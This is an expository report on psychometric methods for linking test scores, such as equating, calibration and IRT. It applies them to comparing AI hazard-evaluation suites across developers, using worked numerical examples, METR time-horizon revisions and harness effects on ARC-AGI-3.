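# Kinds of link between test scores, from equating to social moderation, and what they allow for AI hazard results

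## What it means to link two tests

Psychometricians study educational and psychological testing, and much of their work concerns people who took different tests. A college may have an ACT score for one applicant and an SAT score for another. A government may want to compare reading in two states that test it differently. Psychometricians use the term "link" for any procedure that relates scores on one test to scores on another. Over about a century they have developed several kinds of link, which differ in what the two tests must have in common and in what conclusions the linked scores support.

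AI developers face the same difficulty. They test their models for capabilities that could enable severe harm, such as hacking or biological weapons work, and each developer tends to use its own task suite (a set of tasks and the rules for scoring them). When two developers publish hazard results (the scores on these suites), readers can't tell from the percentages alone which model is more dangerous. One model may score higher because its suite has easier tasks. Anyone who compares the models anyway is relying on a link between the suites, usually an unstated one.

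### Two developers, two suites

In an invented example, developer A uses suite X and developer B uses suite Y, and both say their suites measure the same dangerous capability. Several existing models, the reference models, have taken both suites. They averaged 40% on X, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average) of 15 points, and 50% on Y, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8, where 1 means that scores on one suite exactly determine scores on the other and 0 means that they give no help in a straight-line prediction.

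Developer A's policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that A has set at 60% on test X. Developer B's new model scored 80% on test Y but was not tested on X. Would it have reached A's threshold?

Reading the 80% as a score on X, which would put the model far past the line, is a mistake like reading a Celsius temperature as Fahrenheit. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of a study of whether American school tests could share one scale, makes this comparison: 35 degrees Celsius is 95 degrees Fahrenheit, so a traveller who does not convert will mistake a heat wave for a cold day. The comparison is limited because both thermometers measure the same quantity and the conversion between them is exact, whereas two tests may measure somewhat different things. Even when the tests' content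 matches perfectly, a link between them is an estimate with some error.

### Tests, constructs and populations

A test is a sample of tasks with rules for turning performance into a score. Its construct is the ability it is meant to measure. Constructs such as "mathematical ability" and "offensive cyber capability" can't be observed directly, so testers infer them from how people or models do on particular tasks. Two test suites with the same label can therefore measure different constructs if one consists mostly of finding flaws in source code and the other mostly of moving through a network after a break-in.

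The makers of a professional test build each new version from a blueprint, which specifies the test's content, format and difficulty. Reliability is the degree to which a test would give the same test-takers the same scores again, with fresh tasks of the same kind or on another day. A short test is generally less reliable than a long one. In a suite of only ten tasks, luck on one task can move a model's score by ten percentage points.

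The remaining term, population, causes the most trouble for AI. In testing, it means both the group of test-takers used to estimate a link and the group the link is meant to apply to, which psychometricians call the target population. The two groups should be the same or similar, because links between different tests change with the group. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the example of tables that match ACT scores to SAT scores. The right table for women differs from the right table for men, mainly because mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT total and half of the SAT total used in the tables. A group that does relatively well in mathematics therefore gains more on the SAT than on the ACT.

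Psychometricians worked this out for human test-takers. When the test-takers are AI models, the population on which a developer estimates a link is the set of reference models, and the choice of those models matters a good deal. If A and B add a dozen small, weak models to their reference set, both averages fall, both spreads are likely to widen and the correlation will usually go up, even though the tasks in both suites are the same. The models are also not a random sample. A few companies make most of the strong ones, and models from one company share training data and methods, so thirty models may provide much less information than thirty unrelated students would.

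The target population is even more awkward, because A and B care about the newest model, and developers build new models to be better than the old ones. In the invented case, B's model scored 30 points above the reference average on Y, where few reference models are likely to have scored. Holland, in *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, warns that predictions from one test to another are less accurate for people very unlike those who supplied the data. Moses reports from experience that some of the most serious failures of linking come from estimating a link on one group and applying it to another. Careful staff can often avoid this mistake with school tests, but it is close to the normal situation for frontier AI models.

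### Five kinds of link

Equating connects versions of one test so closely that their scores are interchangeable. Calibration places results from different tests of one construct on a common scale. Projection predicts the score on one test from the score on another, with an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty. Statistical moderation treats two scores as comparable because they hold the same rank in a reference group. Social moderation treats two levels of performance as comparable because a panel of judges has compared the work and decided that they are.

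In 1992, the psychometrician Robert Mislevy gave these procedures a common rationale. He argued that the strength of a link comes from how people built the tests and gathered the evidence. Statistics can measure a relationship between two tests and correct for a difference in difficulty, but they cannot make the tests measure the same thing if their makers did not design them to.

One standard calculation for linking two tests pairs the scores that have the same percentile in some group, so the 75th percentile score on one test is matched with the 75th percentile score on the other. Holland notes that psychometricians use this same calculation for equating, for calibration, for the ACT–SAT tables and for aligning tests of wholly different subjects. It produces interchangeable scores only in equating, where the choice of group makes almost no difference to the result. Moses relays an extreme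 example from Neil Dorans, a colleague of Holland's, in which this kind of method is used to align two columns of independent random numbers. The resulting table would look as tidy as any other, but it would be useless for predicting one column from the other.

A table that converts scores on Y into scores on X does not by itself show what claims the conversion supports. A reader also has to know where the two test suites came from.

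### How the classification grew, and why its order is unsettled

People were calculating links between test scores before there was a theory of linking. In 1914 Truman Kelley criticized a proposal to compare two ways of grading handwriting by multiplying the scores so that both averages came to 50. He showed that this could give absurd results and proposed standard scores instead, which are calculated by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. During the First World War the American army tested over 1.7 million men, using one test for those who could read and write English and another for those who could not, and its statisticians put both on a common seven-step scale. The English test had five forms, of which Form B was harder than the rest, and in Holland's judgment the army probably never adjusted for it. The College Board felt the need to equate forms of the SAT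 only after it gave two in a single year, 1938, and it was equating them by 1941.

Much of the theory since then has appeared in successive editions of one handbook, *Educational Measurement*. In the 1951 edition, John Flanagan warned that links depend on the group, and wrote that comparability for every kind of group was "strictly and logically impossible". William Angoff argued nearly the opposite in 1971, saying that a proper conversion should be the same whichever group supplied the data. Psychometricians now call this property population invariance. They require it of equating, though they concede that no real pair of tests meets the requirement perfectly, and they expect other kinds of link to fall short of it.

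The five-part classification dates from the early 1990s, when American states wanted to compare their own results with national and international ones. Mislevy published his version in 1992. Robert Linn's *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (1993) distinguished the same five kinds but listed them in a different order and called projection "prediction". In the handbook's fourth edition in 2006, Paul Holland and Neil Dorans replaced the single list with three families of links, sorted by purpose. Predicting is meant to give the best guess of an unseen score, scale aligning to put two sets of scores on a common scale, and equating to make scores interchangeable.

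| Kind of link | Mislevy's order | Linn's order | Family in Holland and Dorans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | 1 | 1 | Equating |
| Calibration | 2 | 2 | Scale aligning |
| Projection | 3 | 4 | Predicting |
| Statistical moderation | 4 | 3 | Scale aligning |
| Social moderation | 5 | 5 | None |

Social moderation drops out of the three families because they cover transformations of scores, and a panel's verdict need not involve one.

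Sources disagree over whether projection or statistical moderation is the weaker link because "weak" can mean that a link requires little of the two tests or that it supports few conclusions. The National Research Council calls moderation the weakest form, good only for very general comparisons, while Moses says that prediction and projection have the fewest requirements. Both statements are true. Projection does not require the tests to share a construct or a level of reliability, but it does require people who took both, and an analyst can use their results to work out how far off the predictions tend to be. Moderation can be done when nobody has taken both tests, but then the data provide no direct check on how well the match holds for any one test-taker.

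The three families are more useful than either ranking for the question about B's model. Answering "What would this model have scored on X?" requires a prediction. Answering "Which score on X is as high, among the reference models, as 80% on Y?" requires aligning the two scales. The answers can differ even when both analysts use the same data.

The vocabulary, like the order, is not settled. Depending on the author, "calibration" has meant linking tests for different school grades, estimating the difficulty of individual tasks, or linking a short test to a long one. Moses avoids the word for that reason. This report uses it in the broad sense given above, putting different tests of one construct on a common scale. A developer that says it has "calibrated" its suite against another may mean any of these, so it helps to ask which.

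### Three ways to collect the data

Suppose that A's models average 40% on X and B's models average 50% on Y, and that no model has taken both. Suite Y may be easier, or B's models may be better, and we can't tell which from the averages. Holland treats this as the central problem for equating and for every method of aligning scales. To measure the difference between the tests, the analyst must first remove the difference between the test-takers. Analysts usually do this in one of three ways.

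The simplest design is to give both tests to the same test-takers. Any gap between the averages then comes from the tests. The invented case uses this design, so the ten-point gap between X and Y reflects a difference between the suites. Testers can also correlate the two sets of scores, which gives some evidence of whether the tests measure the same thing. The design has well-known faults when the test-takers are people, because people tire, the first test may give away answers to the second, and months may pass between the two sittings. Testers can have half the group take the tests in reverse order to estimate how much the order mattered.

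Only some of these problems apply to AI models. A model with fixed weights does not tire, and it carries nothing over from one suite to the next if the tester starts each run afresh. The time lag is still a risk when a company updates a model without changing its name. The larger obstacle is access, because someone must run the same models on both suites, and developers have good reasons not to share dangerous tasks or unreleased models.

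Another way is to split a large group at random and give each half one of the tests. Nobody has to sit both tests, and with enough people the halves are equal in ability to within a small error. Moses points out that this design needs larger samples than the single-group design for the same precision. It suits the SAT, which has enormous numbers of candidates, but it suits AI badly because a random split of thirty models may well put most of the strong ones in one half. The design also gives no correlation between the tests, because no model has taken both, and an analyst needs that correlation to make a projection.

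The third way uses an anchor, a set of tasks common to both tests. One group takes X and the anchor, another takes Y and the anchor, and the difference between the groups on the anchor shows how much of the gap between their scores on X and Y is due to ability. One advantage for A and B is that each could run its own models on its own suite plus the shared tasks, so neither would have to hand over a model or a secret task.

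Linking through an anchor requires assumptions that the analyst cannot fully test with the data. No model in A's group has taken Y and no model in B's group has taken X, so the analyst must assume that the relation between the anchor and each suite would hold in the other group. Holland observes that this becomes less plausible as the correlation between the anchor and the suites falls. The National Research Council adds that the anchor must have the same content as the tests it connects. A public benchmark of general programming would therefore make a poor anchor for two suites on network intrusion. So would any set of tasks that had leaked into one developer's training data, because that developer's models would look more capable than they are.

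More data solves only some of these problems. *Coming to Terms*, an interim National Academies report from the same study of American school tests, separates the accuracy of a link from its consistency. Accuracy is like the margin of error in an opinion poll, and it improves as more test-takers supply scores. Consistency means that the link is similar across subgroups, and it depends on the tests themselves and on how they relate to what the test-takers have learned. The report also describes a difficulty that applies closely to AI, which is that the subgroup that matters may be next year's students, for whom nobody has data yet.

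### Four questions about two tests

Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan, who wrote a standard textbook on equating and linking, suggest four questions for judging how alike two tests are. Do people draw the same inferences from the scores? Do the tests measure the same construct? Are they meant for the same population? Do testers give them under the same conditions? Each answer is a matter of degree, and together the answers indicate which kind of link is possible.

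Developer A uses X to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Developer B might use Y for the same purpose, or only to track progress across generations of its models. *Coming to Terms* points out that a link can be valid for one use and invalid for another: a link that is accurate enough to sort schools or districts by quality may be too inaccurate to classify a single student, because individual errors partly cancel out in a large group. A's use is among the harder ones because its threshold applies to one model at a time.

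The correlation of 0.8 is some evidence that X and Y measure the same construct, though weaker evidence than it appears. When Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, the publisher of the new test found a correlation of 0.81 between the old and new mathematics tests among 596 eighth-grade pupils. The National Research Council calls that high but still takes it as a sign of real differences between the tests. Moses reports that Dorans has argued for a correlation of at least 0.866 before anyone publishes a table of matching scores for two different tests. But a correlation can also be low because the tests are unreliable. Two suites that each had a reliability of 0.8 could be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.8 even if they measured exactly the same ability. Without the reliabilities of X and Y, nobody can tell whether their correlation is below 1 because of noise or because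 they measure different things. Comparing the task descriptions would help more than further calculation.

The question about populations is whether both tests were designed for the same kind of test-taker. School tests for neighbouring grades overlap in content, but Holland expects a link between a fourth-grade and a fifth-grade reading test to differ somewhat between fourth-graders and fifth-graders. For AI models, the nearest equivalent to grades is model generations. If A wrote X two years ago for much weaker models and B wrote Y for current ones, X may be mostly too easy for the reference models or Y mostly too hard, and scores bunched near 0% or 100% carry little information about ability.

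Conditions cover everything about how the testing happens. For people, Moses lists instructions, layout, timing, scoring procedures, permitted aids, and whether the test is on paper or a computer. He also includes things outside the tester's control, such as how much the result matters to the test-taker and how they prepared. For a model, most of the first group is part of the harness, which is the software, tools and budget the tester uses to run the model on a task. If A allows one attempt per task and B allows ten, part of the difference between X and Y comes from the harnesses.

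Such details can matter even when each is small. In 1984 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American national school survey, changed several features of how it measured reading, and its 1986 results then showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Investigators found a number of very small effects, none big enough to explain the drop alone, that together had shifted the results substantially.

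The stakes can also cause scores on two linked tests to diverge. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on the national survey. The National Research Council explains that teaching gradually moved towards what the state tests covered, which in effect made those tests easier for each new class, while nobody taught to the national survey. A link estimated at the start therefore became inaccurate. The same could happen to X and Y if B began training its models on tasks like those in Y. Scores on Y would rise faster than the capability they are meant to measure, and a link estimated on the older reference models would overstate how the new models would have scored on X.

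## Equating, which makes scores interchangeable

Two students apply for the same scholarship with scores from a college admissions test that they took on different dates. The testing company used new questions each time so that nobody could benefit from having seen them before. The student with the higher score may simply have had easier questions. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, uses this example to show why testing companies need equating. Psychometricians call each set of questions a form of the test. Even forms built from the same blueprint nearly always differ somewhat in difficulty, and equating adjusts the scores for that difference.

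Simpler remedies don't work well. Reporting raw scores favours whoever got the easier form. A company could instead rescale the scores so that every sitting averages 50, but Kolen points out that if abler students tend to come in August, anyone who knew this would sit the test in February to be compared with weaker students. If a developer rescaled each generation of models this way, the scores would also hide progress, because every generation would average 50.

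Equating is the strongest kind of link. When it succeeds, people can use scores from the two forms for any purpose, as if everyone had taken the same test.

### The five requirements

In 2000 Neil Dorans and Paul Holland compiled five requirements for equating from earlier work. The two tests must measure the same construct and be equally reliable. The conversion must be symmetric, so that converting a score from Y to X and back returns the original score. It must satisfy equity, which means that no test-taker has a reason to prefer one test to the other. It must also be population invariant, which means that it is the same whichever group of test-takers supplied the data.

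Kolen writes that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, not in content. If X mostly tests code reading and Y mostly tests network intrusion, a conversion can correct for Y being easier on average, but a model that is unusually good at reading code will still do worse on Y than expected from its score on X.

Unequal reliability causes a problem that is harder to see. Suppose X has 200 tasks and Y has ten, and an analyst rescales Y's scores to have the same average and spread as X's. The scores now look alike, but much more of the spread on Y is due to luck. A model whose real ability is somewhat above A's threshold of 60% is more likely to score below it on Y than on X, so a developer that wanted to avoid the stronger safeguards would choose Y. Holland notes that putting a short form on the scale of a longer, more reliable one does not make the short form more reliable.

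The symmetry requirement rules out regression, the usual way to predict one score from another, because regression pulls predictions towards the average. An analyst who predicts an X score from a high Y score, then predicts Y from that X score, gets a lower Y score than she started with. If developers used regression to translate A's threshold of 60% on X into a score on Y, they would get one answer by predicting Y from X and another by finding the Y score that predicts 60% on X.

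When equity fails, test-takers gain by choosing which test they take. For example, Holland expects pupils to prefer one of two school tests for distant grades, however an analyst scales the scores. When population invariance fails, the converted score depends on who else took the tests. Two analysts could both use sound methods, one with models from American companies and the other with models from Chinese ones, and reach different verdicts on B's model. Population invariance is the easiest of the five requirements to check with data. It also helps to explain the requirements about construct and reliability, because tests that differ in either tend to give different links in different groups.

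Moses lists a sixth requirement, that testers give both forms under the same conditions, and asks that reliability be high as well as equal. He calls the requirements aspirational and reports that critics have called them vague, impractical or impossible to meet. A mathematical proof supports the last criticism for the equity requirement.

### Lord's result on equity

The proof comes from Frederic Lord, who gave equity an exact definition in 1980. It is not enough that a test-taker can expect the same score on average from either test. At every level of ability, converted scores from Y must have the same distribution as scores from X, including the same amount of luck. If θ stands for ability, x(Y) for a converted Y score and t for any possible score, the condition is:

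P(x(Y) ≤ t | θ) = P(X ≤ t | θ), for every θ and every t

Lord proved that two tests can satisfy this requirement only if both are perfectly reliable or if their unconverted scores already have the same distribution at every level of ability. Since no test is perfectly reliable, and tests of the second kind do not need equating, strict equity is impossible whenever equating is needed.

Suppose suites X and Y each have 100 tasks, the tasks within each suite are equally hard, and Y is the easier suite. A weak model has a 40% chance of passing each task in X and a 60% chance in Y, so its score has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points on either suite. A strong model has an 80% chance per task on X and 95% on Y. Its standard deviation is about 4.0 points on X but only 2.2 on Y, where it is close to the ceiling. A table that converts Y scores to X scores would have to keep the spread of scores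 around 60% the same and nearly double the spread around 95%. A curved table might do that for these two models. But models of similar ability often get the same scores by chance, so one table would have to reproduce the full distribution of X scores for all of them at once, which Lord showed is impossible.

Psychometricians therefore settle for weaker kinds of equity. Under first-order equity, a test-taker can expect the same average score from either form. Under second-order equity, the spread around that average is also the same. Moses describes a theorem that connects these weaker conditions to the rest of the list, and he credits it to Hanson, with later additions by Holland and Dorans. It concerns true scores, which are the averages test-takers would reach over endless repetitions of a test. If the true scores on two forms have an exact straight-line relationship and the forms are equally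 reliable, a linear conversion achieves both weaker kinds of equity.

Testing companies also decide in advance how large an error they will tolerate. They often use a "difference that matters" of half a reported point, because rounding usually removes anything smaller. This is a rule of thumb, since two almost equal converted scores can still round to different reported scores.

### Three formulas

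Suppose instead that A and B had built X and Y as two forms from one blueprint, and that the forms met the requirements well enough. The reference models averaged 40% on X and 50% on Y, with standard deviations of 15 and 20 points. B's new model scored 80% on Y.

Mean equating treats the difference in difficulty as the same at every score. If m stands for the average on a form, the formula is:

x = y − m(Y) + m(X)

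For B's model this gives 80 − 50 + 40 = 70. The method is crude, because one form can be relatively harder for weak test-takers than for strong ones. Linear equating allows for this by matching scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from their averages. With s for the standard deviation:

x = m(X) + [s(X) / s(Y)] × (y − m(Y))

B's model scored 80 on Y, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The score 1.5 standard deviations above the average on X is 40 + (15/20)(80 − 50) = 62.5. Converting 62.5 back to Y gives 50 + (20/15)(62.5 − 40) = 80, as symmetry requires.

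Equipercentile equating matches ranks. Let G(y) be the share of the group that scores y or lower on Y, and let F(x) be the same for X. The converted score is the x at which the two shares are equal:

x = F⁻¹(G(y))

Kolen illustrates this with two forms of the 40-question ACT mathematics test, which over 3,000 students took in randomly assigned groups. A score of 20 on Form 2 and a score of about 17 on Form 1 were both just below the 50th percentile, so the method treats them as equal. A score of 25 on Form 2 matched about 23 on Form 1. Mean equating would have missed this narrowing of the gap from three points to two. Linear equating gave results similar to the equipercentile ones in the middle of the range but differed from them at the extremes.

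Mean and linear equating give the same results if the two standard deviations are equal, and linear and equipercentile equating do so if the two distributions have the same shape. B's model is harder to equate because its score is near the top, where the methods tend to disagree and data are scarce. If thirty reference models had scores that followed a bell curve, only about two of them would have scored above 80% on Y, and an equipercentile conversion at that point would depend on those two.

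Linear equating uses all the models to estimate the line, but the line still has some error. For thirty independent reference models, bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.8, the usual approximation gives the converted score of 62.5 a standard error of about 3 points. A's threshold at 60% is less than one standard error away. More reference models would reduce this random error, but not what Kolen calls systematic error, which arises when the method's assumptions are false or the forms differ in content or reliability.

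The linear formula uses two averages, two standard deviations and B's score, but not the correlation of 0.8 or any information about the tasks. If Y were a test of translating French poetry and the reference models had the same average and spread on it, the formula would still convert 80% to 62.5% and back. Recovering the original score is therefore no evidence that the suites measure the same thing. Analysts do apply the same formulas to unlike tests, but the results then support only a comparison of ranks.

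### What interchangeable scores allow

If X and Y were equated forms, anyone could use a converted Y score wherever an X score is needed. A's policy sets a threshold of 60% on X. B's model, with a converted score of 62.5%, would count as past that threshold, and A would have no grounds to demand that it also take X. The same converted score could go into a chart of progress over time, an average across developers or a study of whether X scores predict real attacks.

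Even though the scores are interchangeable, the model might not score exactly 62.5% on X. If two forms are equally reliable versions of one test, the correlation between them estimates their reliability, so each form here has a reliability of about 0.8. Scores from two sittings on different forms of X would therefore also differ by chance, and the standard deviation of the difference would be about 9.5 points. The converted score is as good as an X score, but it is just as noisy and has every other weakness of X. If 60% on X is a poor sign that a model could cause severe harm, so is a converted 60%.

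### Measuring how far a link varies between groups

Dorans and Holland accompanied their list with a measure of population invariance, the root-mean-square difference. The analyst estimates the link once with everybody's scores and again within each group, and then compares the results at a given score. If x(y) is the conversion from the whole population, xⱼ(y) is the conversion from group j, and wⱼ is the weight given to that group, then:

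RMSD(y) = √( Σ wⱼ [xⱼ(y) − x(y)]² ) / s(X)

Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling, and dividing by the standard deviation on X makes the result comparable across tests. Suppose 80% on Y converted to 62.5% on X with all the reference models, 64.5% with one half of them and 60.5% with the other half. Each half differs from the whole by 2 points, so the RMSD at that score is 2/15, or about 0.13. If A reported X scores in whole percentages, the difference that matters would be half a point and the limit would be 0.5/15, or about 0.03, so the link would fail the check by a wide margin.

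Alina von Davier and Christine Wilson published a check of this kind in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, a collection that von Davier and Liu (2006) edited for Educational Testing Service. They examined the Advanced Placement exam in Calculus AB, which American students take in secondary school for college credit, using data from 163,142 test-takers in 2003 and 145,415 in 2001. Each year's form had 45 multiple-choice questions, 15 of which were common to both years and served as the anchor. The researchers equated the 2003 form to the 2001 form for everyone, then for men and women separately.

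Comparing men and women was a demanding test because men scored about 0.29 standard deviations higher on the shared questions, roughly four times the difference between the two years. Von Davier and Wilson averaged the squared differences over the range of scores for each of three equating methods. The averages were 0.0256, 0.0273 and 0.0275, all well under the limit of 0.047 that corresponds to half a point on this exam. For most purposes, it made no practical difference whether men or women supplied the data.

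The link failed near the top of the scale under the Tucker method, a linear method that uses the anchor to estimate how each group would have done on the form it did not take. There, the link for one gender and the link for everyone were as much as 0.7 points apart. Few students scored that high, so the failure barely affected the average. Earlier work had also found that the link from the 1998 form to the 1999 form varied by gender, enough to affect some students' grades. One good result for a testing programme therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for its next form. For AI models, decisions are made at the top of the scale, so a failure there matters even if it barely affects the average.

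A developer could copy the procedure by grouping reference models by company or by generation, but it would have too few models. With fifteen independent models in each of two groups, the conversion of 80% on Y would have a standard error of about 4.3 points in each group, so a gap of several points between the groups could easily be chance. The developer would need about 1,100 models in each group to reduce the standard error to the half-point that testing companies worry about. A small RMSD from a few dozen models would be weak evidence of invariance, and a large one would be hard to interpret.

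### A revised suite and two harnesses

AI developers and evaluators revise their suites often, and a new version of a suite looks much like a new form of a test. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organization then enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the enlarged suite, the same model's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes.

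The estimate rose by 31 minutes, but the model had not improved. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random noise during runs, with a small share due to new evaluation software. This one model's result also doesn't show that the new suite is easier, because the shift is small compared with the uncertainty in the old estimate. The old estimate had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR blamed on a shortage of long tasks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported.

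METR did not equate the versions. It remeasured models on the larger suite, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the old and new results as separate series. That was the right course, because equating requires equally reliable forms and METR had set out to make the new suite more precise for long tasks. The mix of tasks also changed. Comparing one model's horizon from the old series with another's from the new one means using unlinked scores.

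The revision also changed the trend. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a LessWrong post, reports that the doubling time for horizons, measured since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the older figure implies growth by a factor of about 4.6, and the newer one by about 6.9. The change of suite therefore made a considerable difference to forecasts, even though it barely moved the leading model's score relative to its uncertainty.

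A model's score on the same tasks can change with the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games where an AI agent must work out the rules and goals without instructions. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September: 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

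The 37-point gap is larger than many gaps between competing models. Astra scored 96.7% inside the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The outlet acknowledges in the same article that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the standard harness.

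A table that converted scores from one harness to the other would not solve the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings much like those in the adapter, which retain reasoning and condense long conversations. Astra's score rose by a factor of only 1.6, partly because it had little room left to rise, so a conversion fitted to one model would be wrong for the other. Scores of 99.9% also make it very hard to tell strong models apart. To prevent these problems, testers must use the same harness for every score they mean to equate, though this requirement of equal conditions does not determine which harness better measures what a model can do.

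### Building parallel forms on purpose

A developer that wants to equate two forms has to plan them before testing anything. It could write a pool of tasks from one blueprint, sort them by type and by how long they take a skilled person, and randomly split each category between the two forms. It would then run the same reference models on both forms, with the same tools, number of attempts, time limits and scoring rules. The correlation between scores on the two forms would estimate each form's reliability.

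Test forms made by dividing a pool of tasks at random can still differ in difficulty. The American army picked the questions for its wartime forms at random, and Form B still came out harder. The difference tends to be smaller when the pool is larger. If success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference in average success rate between simple random halves has a standard deviation of 6 points for a 100-task pool and 3 points for a 400-task pool. Sorting the tasks before dividing them reduces the difference, and equating can then adjust for the rest.

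The developer could keep one form secret and use the other for routine testing. If a new model scored much higher on the routine form than its converted score from the secret form, its makers might have trained it, deliberately or not, on the exposed tasks.

Two developers could use this design if an outside body wrote the pool and gave each of them one form. They would also need to agree on a harness, which may be harder than agreeing on tasks, since each developer has reasons to test its models with its own tools. If they could not run the same models on both forms, they would need an anchor of shared tasks. Moses repeats a long-standing rule that an anchor should have at least 20 tasks, or 20% of the test.

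Kolen shows what goes wrong when the anchor's mix of content differs from that of the full forms. In his example, one group of students gets 70% of the questions of one type right and 80% of another type, while a second group does the reverse. Both groups average 75% on a test with equal numbers of each type. If three-quarters of the anchor questions are of the first type, the groups average 72.5% and 77.5% on the anchor, and the analyst will mistake two equally able groups for unequal ones. Developers whose models have different strengths could easily make the same error with a cyber anchor made up mostly of one kind of task.

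Each revision of the suite would add another link, and errors build up along the chain. A study of the SAT found that its verbal and mathematics scales both drifted between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT programme linked each new form to four old ones, which made a faulty link easier to spot and kept any single link from determining the scale.

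## Calibration, which puts tasks and models on one scale

METR could not equate its enlarged suite with the old one, partly because it had built the new suite to be more precise for long tasks. Calibration links tests like these, which measure the same construct but differ in length, difficulty or precision. The analyst ties each test separately to a common scale of ability, rather than converting scores on one test directly into scores on another, and then reports a test-taker's position on that scale with its uncertainty.

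The National Academies use "calibration" for linking tests that share a framework (a general description of what to measure) but differ in their detailed specifications. A table of terms in *Linking and Equating Terminology* (2007) shows that users of Rasch models, described below, often call this procedure "equating".

*Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992) distinguishes several cases of calibration. In the first, testers build a long and a short form of a test from one blueprint. In the second, they draw tests from a pool of tasks that fit a statistical model. Mislevy also included judges' ratings of work on a described scale, though this case has more in common with social moderation.

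### A long form and a short form

Suppose a developer builds a 200-task form and a ten-task form by drawing tasks at random from the same source. An AI model that solves 70% of such tasks has an expected score of 70% on either form, so either score estimates its success rate without conversion. The longer form gives a more precise estimate.

Problems arise with questions about groups, such as how many models would pass a line at 60%. If 100 models each solve exactly half of all such tasks, none of them belongs above that line. On the 200-task form, each has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% by luck, so probably none would pass. On the ten-task form the chance is 38%, so about 38 would seem to have passed.

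No single conversion table can match both the spread of the group's scores and each model's expected score. The developer could shrink the short form's scores until they had the same spread as the long form's, but this would distort the estimates for individual models. Suppose that the true success rates in a more varied group of models average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard deviation of scores would be about 15.4 points on the long form and 21.3 on the short form, so the developer would have to multiply each short-form score's distance from 50 by 0.72. A model that truly solves 80% of tasks would then get a converted score of only about 72% on average.

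Better estimates for individuals don't correct the count either. If true rates and scores both follow bell curves, about 16% of this group truly solve more than 65% of tasks. Raw scores from the short form would put about 24% of the group above that line. Pulling each score towards the group's mean makes errors smaller on average, but would put only about 8% above the line. Moses describes the same pattern in item response theory, where one common kind of ability estimate varies more than true ability and another is pulled towards the average. To find the share above a line, an analyst has to estimate the spread of true ability, for instance by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the scores.

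### Task difficulty and ability on one scale

In Mislevy's second case the tasks in the pool can differ in difficulty, so two test-takers who solve 70% of different selections may not be equally able. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of every task along with the ability of every test-taker. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960. If θ is the test-taker's ability and b the task's difficulty, the chance of success is:

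P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The formula is easier to use in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, because the logit of P is θ − b. A test-taker whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One logit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two logits more raise it to 88%.

The two-parameter model gives each task a slope, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On a task with a steep slope, the chance of success rises quickly as ability passes the task's difficulty, so the task clearly separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

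Psychometricians disagree over which model to prefer. Under the Rasch model, the number of tasks solved contains all the information in the data about ability, and tasks keep the same order of difficulty for everyone. Moses reports that the two-parameter model fits real data more closely. But its usual ability estimates give more weight to tasks with steep slopes, so the weights may no longer match the test's blueprint. Some Rasch users remove tasks that don't fit, and Moses warns that this can narrow the construct. If a developer removed every network intrusion task from a cyber suite because those tasks didn't fit, the scale might be neater, but it would no longer measure the same construct.

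Once the analyst knows the difficulties, any selection of tasks from the pool gives an estimate of ability on the same scale. If the tasks are equally hard and the Rasch model holds, the standard error of the estimate in logits is:

SE = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

If the tasks are equally difficult, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 1/√(np(1 − p)) logits, where n is the number of tasks and p is the share solved. A model that solves 80% of ten tasks has a standard error of 0.79 logits, and one that solves 80% of 200 tasks has a standard error of 0.18. Tasks that are very easy for a model provide little information about its ability. On a 50-task suite, the standard error is 0.35 logits for a score of 80% but 0.65 for a score of 95%. A perfect score gives no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits the data better.

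A testing company can convert abilities back into ordinary scores. In an example from *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991), an expected score of 45 on a new form corresponds to an ability of 1.59, which corresponds to an expected score of 43.3 on the old form. The conversion is strictly valid only for true scores. Testing companies apply it to the scores people actually got, and Cook and Eignor concede that they have no theoretical justification for this, though studies suggest that the results are reasonable.

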